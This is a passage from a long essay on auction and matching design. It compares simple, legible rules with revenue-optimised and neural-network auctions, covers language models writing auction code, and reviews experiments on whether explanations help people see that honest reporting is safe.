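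Groceries are a competitive business, and most of the volunteers in the Instacart test could have bought their eggs elsewhere. The price differences lasted only because shoppers couldn't see one another's screens. If a line under the price had read "other customers are paying $3.99 for this", almost everyone would have asked for the lower price, and the test would have been impossible to run.

The volunteers' comparison worked because it put the actual prices side by side and reached a large audience. A vague notice, such as "Prices may vary", would probably have had much less effect. Instacart stopped the tests for everyone, so shoppers who never read the report benefited too.

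## How much efficiency a legible rule gives up

Stopping a price test costs a company little, but replacing an optimised rule with one that people can understand might cost much more. If the optimised rule does some good, the company won't be the only one to lose. Researchers have measured this loss more precisely than hidden costs, because they can compare rules on paper or in simulation. But most of them measure it in revenue, so much of what they count as loss is money that bidders would keep under the rule they can understand.

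### Two items and one buyer

A seller has two items and one possible buyer. The buyer's value for each item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the two values are independent, and having both items is worth the sum of their values. The seller knows all this but not the values themselves.

If the seller prices each item separately at $p$, the buyer takes it with probability $1-p$. Expected revenue per item is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.50, so the seller earns 0.500 from the two items together.

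Suppose the seller offers only the pair, at a price $b$ of at most 1. The buyer refuses if the two values add up to less than $b$. The values are a random point in a square with sides of 1, so the probability of refusal is the area of the triangle in one corner where the sum is below $b$, which is $b^2/2$. Expected revenue is therefore $b(1-b^2/2)$, which peaks at about 0.544 when $b=\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.816.

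The seller can also offer a choice, with either item for $a$ or both for $b$, where $b$ is less than $2a$. The second item then costs an extra $b-a$. The buyer takes only the first item if it is worth at least $a$ and the second is worth less than $b-a$, which has probability $(1-a)(b-a)$. The same goes for taking only the second. The buyer takes nothing if each item is worth less than $a$ and the pair less than $b$, which has probability $a^2-(2a-b)^2/2$. In all other cases the buyer takes both, so revenue is

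$$2a(1-a)(b-a)+b\left[1-2(1-a)(b-a)-a^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(2a-b)^2\right].$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $a$ simplifies to $2(b-a)(2-3a)$, so the best price for a single item is 2/3 whatever the pair costs. With $a$ at 2/3, the slope with respect to $b$ is zero when $\tfrac{3}{2}b^2-4b+\tfrac{7}{3}=0$, which gives $b=(4-\sqrt{2})/3$, or about 0.862, and the menu earns 0.549.

The economists Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved that no other rule earns more. Dütting and colleagues report that their menu-learning network, RochetNet, found essentially the same rule after about ten minutes of training. If the top value is £1, the rule would fit on a shop sign: "Either for 67p, both for 86p." The seller in this case loses no revenue by using a legible rule.

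The same geometry gives the buyer's side:

| Rule | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each item at 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Only the pair, at 0.816 | 0.544 | 0.274 | 0.819 |
| Best menu | 0.549 | 0.255 | 0.804 |

Switching from separate prices to the pair helps both the seller and the buyer. Moving from there to the best menu earns the seller another 0.005 but costs the buyer 0.019.

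The best menu is sometimes stranger than this. Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, describe a buyer who values each of two items at 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The best menu offers both items for 4 or, for 1, a ticket with a half chance of winning one item of the buyer's choice. It earns 3.39 on average, compared with 3.33 from selling each item at 2. The buyer can read this menu easily, but probably wouldn't guess why the shop is running a raffle. (It collects something from buyers who value one item at 1 and the other at 2, without tempting keener buyers away from the pair.)

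### What simple rules can always earn

With a single item, a simple rule often gives up no revenue. If the bidders' values are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, Roger Myerson's theory shows that a second-price auction with the right reserve price maximizes revenue. When the bidders' distributions differ, the optimal auction treats bidders differently. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that, under similar assumptions, a second-price auction with the same reserve for everyone still earns at least a quarter of the maximum.

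With two items and one buyer, Hart and Nisan prove that separate prices always earn at least 50% of the maximum if the values are independent, and at least 73% if they also follow the same distribution. The guarantee gets weaker as the number of items grows. A seller with ten items like those in the first example earns 2.5 by pricing them separately and 3.478 with the best rule that Dütting and colleagues list. But offering all ten together for about 3.9 earns roughly 3.45, because the total value of ten items is much easier to predict than the value of one.

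Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) generalize this observation in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer*. For one buyer with independent values, selling the items separately or as a single bundle, whichever earns more, always yields at least a fixed share of the maximum revenue, however many items there are. That share is one sixth in the improved version of their theorem. The proof divides each item's possible values into ordinary ones and rare, very high ones. If most of the revenue comes from the rare high values, separate prices can capture a good part of it. If most comes from the ordinary values and their total is large, the total is also predictable, so one price for the bundle works well.

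Babaioff and colleagues think a useful auction should be "simple to describe and transparent in its execution", partly because optimal but complex designs may go unused.

A guarantee of one sixth of the maximum is poor for a seller, but it is a floor for every possible distribution, and the simple rules can earn much more on a particular one. In the two-item example, separate prices earn 91% of the maximum and the bundle earns 99%. Babaioff and colleagues show that the guarantee fails with several bidders, where the better of the two simple rules can fall arbitrarily far behind the maximum as the number of items grows. Andrew Yao later proved a fixed-share guarantee for several bidders using a different rule.

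### When values are correlated

These guarantees depend on the values being independent. Hart and Nisan prove in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) that without independence, no menu of limited size can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum revenue, even with one buyer and two items. If the limit is ten million lines, for example, there is some pattern of values for which the best menu of that size earns less than 1% of what a longer one would.

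A small example shows where the extra money comes from. A shop sells A and B, which cost nothing to supply, to three groups of customers:

- 1,000 people want only A, and value it at 1.
- 100 people want only B, and value it at 10.
- 20 people want both, and value each at 50.

The best separate prices are 1 for A and 10 for B, which bring in 2,220. Suppose the shop keeps those prices but limits each customer to one purchase, which can be A, B, or the pair for 51. The 20 keenest customers would gain 49 from either A alone or the pair, so a penny off the pair is enough to make them choose it. Revenue rises to about 3,020. With lotteries on the menu and a wider spread of values, the advantage over any short menu can grow without limit.

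But this menu charges 51 for two things that cost 11 separately, so it works only if the shop can stop people from coming back for a second purchase. *Buy-many mechanisms are not much better than item pricing* (Chawla, Teng and Tzamos, 2019) shows that the huge gaps come from this restriction. If buyers can combine as many menu options as they like, separate prices earn at least the maximum revenue divided by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. This holds for any pattern of values, however correlated. *Fine-Grained Buy-Many Mechanisms Are Not Much Better Than Bundling* (2022) shows that letting a buyer take as many options as there are items is enough to limit the gap.

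So much of the theoretical case for complicated menus depends on stopping buyers from combining options when that would get them a better deal. A seller can enforce a limit of one purchase when customers have accounts and the goods are personal, as with airline seats, but enforcing it in a supermarket is much harder. Some loss remains even when buyers can combine options. Chawla and colleagues construct cases in which no reasonably short rule does better than the logarithmic factor, so a seller with thousands of items and strongly correlated values could lose a lot by keeping its rule short.

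Hart and Nisan's worst cases need some values to be enormously larger than others. They show that if every value for two goods lies between known lower and upper limits, a menu of moderate size can come as close to the maximum revenue as the seller likes. The required size grows only with the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the two limits.

Menu size is also a rough guide to what people can understand, as Hart and Nisan acknowledge. Ten separately priced items allow 1,023 different purchases, but the buyer needs to know only ten prices. A short rule can also be puzzling. In their 2012 paper, Hart and Nisan suggest a notion of "conceptual complexity", because someone can compute the optimal rule exactly and still not understand why it has that form. They cite a result by Hart and Philip Reny that the maximum revenue can fall when buyers value the goods more.

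### What neural auctions add

The theory says little about ordinary cases with several bidders and items, so the evidence there comes mostly from simulations. Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, compare their menu-based network with simpler rules and with older networks that are only approximately strategy-proof. In the following results, each value is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and "separate" means the best single-item auction for each item:

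| Bidders and items | Separate | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer | Measured regret of the latter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2 and 5 | 2.083 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.592 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3 and 5 | 2.657 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |

GemNet's regret is zero by design. In the first three rows, it earns 5% to 11% more than separate auctions, a real gain for a large seller. As far as anyone knows, that is roughly how much a seller in these settings gains from using a strategy-proof but less legible rule.

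The exact figures need some caution. Wang and colleagues report two different revenues for GemNet with two bidders and two items (0.878 and 0.8979) and with three bidders and three items (1.6748 and 1.6546). The 3.124 in the last row also looks doubtful. A seller with ten items could run that auction twice, on five items each time, and collect about 6.25 from three bidders, but RegretNet earned only 5.541 from three bidders and ten items. Either RegretNet missed a lot of revenue or 3.124 is too high.

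Wang and colleagues also tested GemNet on two-item problems that Yao had solved exactly. In one, two bidders each value each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and at 7 with probability 0.7. GemNet earned 12.74, the proven maximum, while the comparison gives 10.92 for separate auctions. But a seller can also earn 12.74 in separate auctions with a rule that fits in one line, a reserve price of 7 on each item. At least one bidder values a given item at 7 with probability 0.91, and 2 × 0.91 × 7 = 12.74. The figure for separate auctions therefore seems to be a mistake, and the network's apparent gain of 17% is zero.

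The remaining advantage shrinks as more bidders compete. When the two possible values are 3 and 4, the maximum revenue with two bidders is 7.1% above what plain second-price auctions earn. The difference falls to 3.5% with three bidders, 0.6% with five and 0.02% with eight. RegretNet's advantage also shrank. With ten items, it earned 4.4% more than separate auctions with three bidders but only 0.9% more with five (6.778 compared with 6.716). Dütting and colleagues note that separate auctions become optimal as the number of bidders grows, so a seller who wants more revenue may do better to attract another bidder than to train a network.

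Some of the revenue that approximately strategy-proof networks earn in simulation isn't really available. For one item, three bidders and an awkward distribution of values, Myerson's theory puts the maximum at 2.368 for any strategy-proof auction. GemNet earned 2.346. The better of RegretNet and RegretFormer earned 2.531, 7% more than the maximum, with a measured regret of only 0.008. The simulated bidders were honest even though honesty wasn't quite their best strategy, and real bidders might not be.

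The two 2026 studies described earlier make this worry more serious. RegretFormer's regret was far higher than first reported, and once Guo, Liu and Conitzer made RegretNet exactly strategy-proof, it no longer beat a well-chosen reserve price in a five-bidder auction. Their own certified networks did much better, so opacity can still bring gains there, but the gains are smaller than the early papers suggested.

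The simulations also train every network on unlimited examples from the true distribution. Curry and colleagues point out that most of these papers assume at least hundreds of thousands of samples, which a seller of office buildings or radio licences will never have. A simple rule has fewer numbers to fit, so it needs less data. Nobody seems to have tested a general neural auction against a well-tuned simple one with real bidders. The gains sellers have measured in the field, such as Yahoo's, came from tuning a single number.

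GemNet's auctions are easier to read than RegretNet's. In plots of the auction with two bidders and two items, the regions where a bidder wins one item, both or neither have sharp edges under GemNet and blurred ones under RegretNet. GemNet's network generates a menu of 300 options, or 1,000 if there are more than five items. Typically over 99% of the options cost more than they are worth to the bidder, so software could show each bidder the two or three that matter, though that shortlist would hold for only one set of rival bids.

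### Mechanisms written as code

Language models might offer a way to keep most of the revenue and get a rule that people can read. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Jiayuan Liu, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer have a model write the rule as a short Python function, then improve it by trial and error. For an auction with one item and two bidders, the process works like this:

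1. The researchers leave the allocation function blank. It must take the two bids and return three scores, one for each bidder and one for keeping the item. The highest score wins.
2. The language model sees some earlier attempts and writes a new function, by changing a number, combining two ideas or trying something different.
3. A fixed piece of code, which the researchers wrote by hand, repairs the function to make the auction strategy-proof.
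4. The program runs the repaired auction on thousands of simulated bids. The average revenue is the function's score, and good functions become examples for later rounds.

The repair relies on the requirement that raising a winning bid never makes it lose. The code replaces the winner's bid with 1, the highest possible value, and lowers it in tiny steps until the bidder would no longer win. The bid at which it stops is the price. If that price is above the winner's real bid, the seller keeps the item.

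Liu and colleagues tested this with two bidders whose values were correlated. They divided the square of possible values into 25 smaller squares and gave each a different probability. The average revenues were:

| Method | Revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Myerson's auction, adapted for awkward distributions | 0.3857 |
| Evolved code | 0.3857 |
| Evolved code, trained to imitate RegretNet | 0.3857 |
| RegretNet | 0.3878 |

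RegretNet's advantage is 0.5%, and some or all of it may come from regret, which the comparison doesn't report. On this evidence, readable code costs the seller almost nothing. But the evolved code earned no more than a method from 1981, and the comparison covered only one distribution with two bidders.

In an earlier test, the system rediscovered a formula of Myerson's, but this is weak evidence that it can invent rules. GPT-3.5 took about 200 rounds to find the formula. Stronger models produced it in one or two because it was in their training data. When the researchers deleted the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the instructions, GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, stopped recognising the problem and had to search for the formula as GPT-3.5 had. All these models are now old, so current ones might find better rules.

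Whether a bidder could use the code is a separate matter. One of the functions that Liu and colleagues print, about ten lines long, multiplies each bid by a "correlation factor", which is 1 minus the difference between the bids. The score for keeping the item is half the difference. If the bids are 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6, so the first bidder scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and keeping the item scores 0.30. Anyone reading the function would conclude that the first bidder wins.

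But the first bidder doesn't get the item. The repair code tests a bid of 1, which makes the difference 0.7, lowers the bidder's score to 0.30, and raises the score for keeping the item to 0.35. Since a bid of 1 would lose, the code sets the price at 1, above the actual bid of 0.9, and the seller keeps the item. The other cases show that the repaired auction follows a much simpler rule: the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, unless the lower bid is below 1/3, when there is no sale. Nobody would get this rule from reading the function, though any bidder could understand it once it was stated.

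Even the researchers may have misread one of their examples. They describe a function that always picks the same winner as an auction with a reserve of 0.5 would, and report that it earns more than that auction because the repair step gives it different prices. But in their printed code, the repair step depends only on who wins, so two functions that always pick the same winner must produce the same prices.

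The evolved code is still clearly better than a network's weights. If the seller publishes it, anyone with a laptop can check an outcome. Short code also helps experts test rules and prove things about them before anyone uses them, which is mainly what Liu and colleagues want. The repair step gives bidders strategic clarity by making honest bidding safe, whatever the language model wrote. For most bidders, the most useful document would probably be a sentence explaining this guarantee, followed by a plain summary of the *repaired* rule. A language model could draft the summary, but someone would have to check it against the final auction, since a summary of the evolved code alone could be wrong.

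### Welfare is a different measure

A rule can raise revenue without raising welfare. In the example with one buyer, switching from separate prices to the pair raised both, but switching from the pair to the best menu raised revenue and lowered welfare. When an item's value to a bidder doesn't depend on what else they win, and the seller has no use for the items, plain second-price auctions already maximise welfare, so a more complex rule can't increase it.

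When two bidders' values for two items are drawn from the uniform distribution, the seller and bidders can gain at most 1.333 in total. Second-price auctions give the seller 0.667 and the bidders 0.667. GemNet's auction gives the seller 0.878, so the bidders keep at most 0.455, about a third less than in second-price auctions. They probably keep even less, because revenue-maximising auctions leave some items unsold. A regulator who cared only about total welfare would choose second-price auctions even if legibility had no value.

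Complexity is more likely to improve welfare in other problems. In some, items are worth more together than apart, as with neighbouring radio licences, so the best allocation can be hard to compute. In others, no seller receives the money, so any payment that participants don't get back is wasted. The rules in the investment game with learned redistribution were also judged on something other than revenue, but the designers could describe the winning rule in a sentence.

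Liu and colleagues studied a case with no seller. Four people want one unit each of a good, and there are two units. The two highest bidders win, and each pays the third-highest bid. This makes honesty the best strategy, but there is no seller to receive the payments. If the values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the winners pay 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. The designer wants to refund as much of this money as possible without ever paying out more than it collected. Nobody's refund can depend on their own bid, because that could give them a reason to lie.

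A rule that researchers devised by hand gives each person half of the lowest bid among the other three. Here the top three get 0.1 each and the last gets 0.2, so 0.5 of the 0.8 goes back. With values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, payments also average 0.8. The tests gave these results:

| Refund rule | Average refunded |
| --- | --- |
| Hand-made rule | 0.4935 |
| Evolved code | 0.5838 |
| Evolved code, trained to imitate a neural network | 0.5917 |
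| Neural network | 0.6254 |

Before refunds, the four people together keep 0.6 on average, because the winners' values total 1.4 and the winners pay 0.8. After refunds, the four keep about 1.09 under the hand-made rule, 1.19 under the better code and 1.23 under the network. The code leaves them about 9% better off than the hand-made rule, and the network adds another 3%. Because these gains go to the participants, they are a much better argument for complexity than anything in the auction results.

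The code is again less readable than it looks, because it also needs a repair step. If the proposed refunds would exceed the money collected, the program cuts them. So that a person's own bid doesn't affect their cut, the program calculates the cut needed for every bid that person could have made and applies the largest. The readable function therefore shows participants only the most they could get back, and finding the actual refund takes a computer. The hand-made rule never needs repair, and participants could check it by hand.

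## Whether explanation helps people understand and choose well

Telling participants that honesty is safe helps them only if they believe it and act on it, and many people don't. New doctors in the United States get their first jobs through a national clearinghouse that uses a version of deferred acceptance, the procedure Boston adopted for its schools. The clearinghouse prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in the order they prefer them. This is good advice, because an applicant's chance of gaining by any other ranking is about 1 in 10,000, according to simulations cited in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024). Yet 17% of applicants in one survey said they had submitted a different ranking. When medical students who had just been through the process used the same algorithm in an experiment with money at stake, 23% misreported their preferences.

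Evidence from Israel and Hungary comes closer than those figures to showing that people lost out. Students there can rank the same degree programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Some ranked the version without the scholarship higher, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. The organisers of the Israeli scheme had given applicants a lecture demonstrating that honest ranking was best.

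Applicants have some reason to doubt assurances that honesty is safe. The American clearinghouse once made this claim about an older algorithm, for which it was false, and Google wrongly described its early ad auction as if it were strategy-proof. Li thinks both errors were unintentional, but applicants who can't see why honesty is safe still have to trust the operator.

### Why a rising price is easier

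*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers a theory of why people find some strategy-proof rules harder than others. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values an item at 10 has nothing to gain by bidding 11 instead of 10, but may be tempted to because a bid of 11 might win the item for 4, a gain of 6, while a bid of 10 might lose and gain nothing. This comparison is misleading because whenever 11 wins at a price of 4, 10 would have won at 4 too. To see this, the bidder has to compare 10 with 11 for each possible rival bid, and people are bad at this kind of reasoning.

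Now suppose the auction is one where the price rises until only one bidder is left, and the price has reached 6. A bidder who values the item at 10 gets nothing by quitting. A bidder who stays until 10 will either win at a price between 6 and 10 or lose and pay nothing, so staying is never worse than quitting. Once the price passes 10, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth to the bidder. The bidder can therefore decide when to quit without thinking about the rival.

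Li's definition generalises this. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant.

Li proves that participants in such mechanisms can recognise their best strategy from a partial description of what the organiser may ask them, what they may answer and which outcomes could follow. They don't need to know how the outcome depends on anyone else. Li also proves that these mechanisms produce exactly the allocation rules an organiser can carry out when its promises to each participant cover only what that participant can observe. The mechanisms therefore offer both strategic clarity and checkability, which conflict in sealed-bid auctions.

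Li tested the theory on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Some groups bid for cash prizes in sealed second-price auctions and others in rising-price auctions. They then played an unfamiliar version in which the winner had to beat the next bidder by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that much more. Finally, each group divided four cash prizes whose values everyone could see, either by submitting ranked lists, which a computer processed in a random order of priority, or by taking turns to pick.

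| Task | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Rising price or turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary auction, average price error | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Dividing prizes, games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. In the ordinary auction, a winner who bid honestly could expect a profit of about $4, and the early errors under sealed bids were twice that.

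The results for the prizes are the most surprising, because the students only had to put four sums of money in order. In a separate one-off version with prizes of up to $15, a third of the students who submitted lists got the order wrong, and those students lost $2.30 each on average. Some economists think fear of disappointment, rather than confusion, could explain some of the errors. A person who hates disappointment might give a lower rank to a prize they are unlikely to win, to avoid getting their hopes up.

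Later work questions whether obviousness is what helps. Li cites a laboratory experiment in which people bid more honestly in sealed auctions when the presentation brought out the similarity to a rising-price auction. The experimenters worked with about 340 students in Berlin, copying the two auctions from Li's 2017 study and adding three formats in between. In one of these, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise while the computer dropped each bidder out at the price they had bid. The students could not act while the clock ran, so by Li's definition honest bidding was no more obviously the best choice than in an ordinary sealed auction.

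After the first three rounds, this replay accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed bids to a live rising price. Letting students bid live added another 12%, which could be chance. Almost all the rest came from showing live bidders how many rivals were still in, which in theory should make no difference. Live bidding did reduce mistakes in the first round, which matters to people who take part only once, but this may be because students were more familiar with rising prices.

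An online exchange whose auctions have to finish in milliseconds could therefore keep its sealed bids and replay a few auctions for bidders afterwards. This would cost the exchange little, and it would give regular bidders much of the benefit of a rising-price auction if the Berlin results hold outside the laboratory. The same approach would not help a family that applies to a school only once.

### Telling people what is left for them

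Schools can't simply switch to a rising price or let children take turns, because theorists have shown that no obviously strategy-proof procedure gives the same results as deferred acceptance unless the schools' priorities meet very restrictive conditions. A school district that wants those results has to explain deferred acceptance better.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, propose a "menu description", which has two steps:

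1. Use only the other participants' reports to work out which outcomes are open to you. This is your menu.
2. Give you whichever item on the menu you ranked highest.

The argument for honesty is then simply that your ranking can't change the menu, and an honest ranking gets you your favourite thing on it.

For deferred acceptance, the first step is to leave the child out and have the schools make offers to the other children, in order of priority. Each child keeps the best offer so far and turns down the rest, and a rejected school moves on to the next child on its list. When the offers stop, the menu consists of every school that has an empty place or would rather have the child left out than the one it ended up with.

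Suppose that Maya, Sam and Leo are applying to three schools with one place each:

| School | Order of priority | | Child | Order of preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sam, Maya, Leo | | Maya | A, B, C |
| B | Sam, Maya, Leo | | Sam | A, B, C |
| C | Leo, Maya, Sam | | Leo | B, A, C |

To find Maya's menu, we run the match without her. Schools A and B both make an offer to Sam, who keeps A. School C makes an offer to Leo. After Sam's rejection, B also makes an offer to Leo, who prefers it and drops C. C then makes an offer to Sam, who prefers to stay at A. So Sam has A, Leo has B, and C has an empty place.

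School A gives Sam priority over Maya, so it isn't on her menu, and no ranking gets her in. Her menu has School B, which gives her priority over Leo, and School C, which is empty. If Maya ranks the schools honestly, she gets B. If she worries about wasting her first choice on A and moves B to the top, she still gets B. If she puts C first to be very safe, she gets C, which she likes least.

The ordinary version of deferred acceptance gives Maya the same result, but the reason is harder to see. Maya applies to A and loses to Sam, then applies to B and displaces Leo. Leo applies to A, is rejected, and ends up at C. A parent watching this might well suspect that Maya's failed application to A had put her at a disadvantage.

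The menu version also has a drawback, which is that it gives Maya's place but not the other children's. Leo has a place at B when her menu is calculated but gets C in the actual assignment. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no slight change to the usual step-by-step account of deferred acceptance can fix this. Any account that starts from the children's favourites, assigns everyone and also works out one child's menu along the way has to keep track of far more than a single provisional list of places. A district needs two separate documents to explain how it assigns everyone and to show one family why it is safe to rank schools honestly, and most families will have to trust that the two are consistent.

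### Knowing the steps without seeing the point

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested these descriptions on 542 people, about half of them at Cornell University and half online. Each participant competed with three computerised players for four cash prizes. The researchers randomly gave participants one of five descriptions, coached them on it and had them rank the prizes in ten paid rounds, all of which used deferred acceptance. An 18-question test then measured how well they understood that honest ranking was safe.

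| What participants learned | Score on the test | Honest rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step of the usual procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Every step of the menu version | 58% | 50% |
| Only that there is a menu, which their ranking can't affect, and that they get their favourite from it | 71% | 59% |
| Only a plain-English textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |

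By the end of their training, 76% of the people who learned the usual procedure could work out a complete assignment without a mistake at the first attempt. But they understood strategy-proofness no better than people who had learned almost nothing. More than half of them got all five practical questions wrong, including whether they might sometimes need to rank the most valuable prize second or lower. On these questions, every group except the one with the short menu description did worse than guessing would have, evidently because many people had a definite but mistaken theory of how to play.

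People learned the most from the short menu description, even though it revealed the least about how the rule worked. Adding the full instructions for calculating the menu eliminated the benefit, probably because people missed the important sentence among the details.

Behaviour changed much less than understanding. The short menu description raised test scores by 15 percentage points compared with the usual procedure, but raised honest rankings by only 3 points, which could be chance. Gonczarowski and colleagues offer a partial explanation. People who scored below about 75% on the test ranked honestly in 46% of rounds, whether their scores were low or middling, while those who scored higher did so in 83%. Better understanding seems to make no difference to behaviour until people pass that level, and only 43% passed it even with the best description.

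This pattern may exaggerate what better teaching could achieve. The researchers had not planned the analysis, and people who think carefully might score well and rank honestly whatever explanation they get. The short description also helped Cornell students more than people online, and people with higher scores on a reasoning test more than others. If the same happened with school places, the families who most need help could gain less from an explanation than other families.

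The experiment deliberately left out any direct recommendation to rank honestly. Earlier studies generally found that such advice leads more people to report honestly, but not everyone. A school district could combine the advice with the short menu description, so that families who don't trust the advice have a reason to follow it. But few families would get the training these participants had. Even the short description came with exercises and feedback, in a session that typically lasted 40 minutes.

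### When more information makes people less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that showing people exactly how a rule rewards them for honesty can backfire. They studied a payment rule that researchers use to get people to say how likely they think something is.

In each round, the experimenters secretly selected a red or a blue urn. They told participants the probability of red, for example 80%, and asked them to state it. The honest answer was to repeat the number. If the true probability is $p$ and the participant reports $q$, the chance of winning an $8 prize is $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn is red and $1-q^2$ if it is blue. Weighting these by how likely each colour is gives an overall chance of

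$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q=p$. So an honest report gives the participant the best chance of winning, whatever the true probability and their attitude to risk.

But participants saw the two chances separately. With the slider at 80%, the screen showed a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. At 70%, the figures were 91% and 51%. Moving from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance of winning because red is four times as likely as blue, but it looks attractive because it gives up 5 points to gain 15. The move loses 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and gains 0.2 × 15 = 3, a net loss of one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

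Danz and colleagues told all participants that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning, and varied only the numbers they provided. Participants who saw no numbers gave false answers 21.7% of the time. Those who saw their chances gave false answers 41.5% of the time, most often by moving towards 50%. The rate was 32.5% among those who also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. Another group learned their chances gradually from feedback after each round, and their false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

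The payment rule was incentive-compatible, meaning that truthful reporting was the best choice, but only for someone who cares solely about the overall chance of winning, as the model assumes. Real people may miscalculate that chance. The calculator removed the drift towards 50%, which suggests that miscalculation was part of the problem. People may also care about more than the overall chance. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is, and a few participants said they chose it for that reason. Someone who dislikes having their chances depend on the colour of the urn could reasonably give up a few cents to avoid it. Information made these people's answers less truthful, but it may have helped them choose what they wanted.

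The finding extends beyond one laboratory and one payment rule. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods of this kind discourage honest answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online experiment in which people made larger errors and took longer under the same payment rule than when they were simply asked what they thought.

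A good lesson for designers is to put the guarantee first and make the numbers available to anyone who wants them, including experts who can check the claim, rather than keep the details to themselves. The participants without numbers did well because the experimenters' assurance was true, but a dishonest operator could give the same assurance. When Danz and colleagues offered the group without numbers the full payment rule at the end of the session, one person out of 60 asked for it.

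### Satisfied or better informed?

Other research looks at explaining results afterwards to people who may not like them. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, surveyed this work when the field was young. Most of the explanations justified a result by a principle it respected, such as fairness, or compared it with an alternative. The survey found no work on helping people follow how the rule produced the result. Of the 19 works in its main comparison, seven tested explanations on people.

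These tests mainly measured whether people were satisfied, accepted the result or thought it was fair. In one, people who saw only their own share of the rent thought the division was unfair, while those who saw everyone's preferences and results thought it was fair. In another, on ranked-choice voting, explanations most affected people whose least favourite candidate had won.

Greater satisfaction can come from greater understanding, but it can also come from a reassuring tone or a flattering comparison. The people who saw the whole rent agreement had information they could use to judge it, and some may have corrected a mistaken first impression. Suryanarayana and colleagues write that an explanation should show a dissatisfied participant that the mechanism as a whole is fair, and that the participant "needs to make peace with it". That aim is sensible if the mechanism is fair, but convincing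 people that an unfair mechanism is fair does harm.

An example from the survey shows how little a true explanation can guarantee. Three housemates share a flat with three rooms and a total rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Suppose each gets their preferred room, but the first pays the whole rent. This division is envy-free, which means that nobody would rather have another person's room at that person's rent. The first housemate gains nothing by paying $3 for a room they value at $3, but they would also gain nothing from a free room that is worthless to them. If each paid $1 instead, the division would still be envy-free, and everyone would gain $2. A website could truthfully defend either division by telling the housemates that it is envy-free.

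An operator could therefore win acceptance of a bad rule without lying, by choosing which principle to mention or which comparison to make in its explanation. ZipRecruiter, for example, could have left out its old price. The operator may also have a motive. Li mentions a theoretical argument that a designer can sometimes do better with a complex mechanism that confuses unsophisticated participants.

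The tests in the survey don't show how often explanations mislead people in this way. Researchers could explain a fair rule to one group and an unfair rule to another, in the same style. If acceptance rose equally in both groups, the explanations would be working as persuasion. If the explanations informed people, the second group should become less willing to accept its rule.

### Which results apply to learned rules

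None of these experiments used a rule learned by a neural network, so applying their findings to one takes some inference. The results on menus apply most directly, because every strategy-proof rule has a menu description, however complicated the rule is. GemNet's menus already work almost exactly this way. A seller could give bidders a short, accurate menu description even though nobody can read the network.

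Opacity in rules like this may harm people's choices less than one would expect. Participants who could carry out every step of deferred acceptance chose little better than people who knew almost nothing about it. Nobody could work through a network's tens of thousands of numbers by hand, but on this evidence, being able to do so might not help people bid.

A US government auction that ended in 2017 gave bidders a simple choice, even though they couldn't follow the calculations behind it. The government paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. To decide which stations it could do without, it had to avoid interference between thousands of them, and Li says that most bidders lacked the computing power to check the algorithms. But each station only had to respond to a series of falling offers. Its best strategy was to stay in while the offer was more than its rights were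 worth to it and then quit, and it could see this without knowing how the next offer was calculated. The strategy would be the same if a learning system set the size of each cut, provided that offers never went back up, but the station still wouldn't know whether the offers were fair.

The short menu description would be false for RegretNet, because a bidder's own bid can affect its price. These experiments didn't test the weaker message, "you can gain very little by lying." The medical clearinghouse isn't quite strategy-proof either, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining is small enough to ignore. RegretFormer's regret also seemed small, but a better search then found far more profitable lies.

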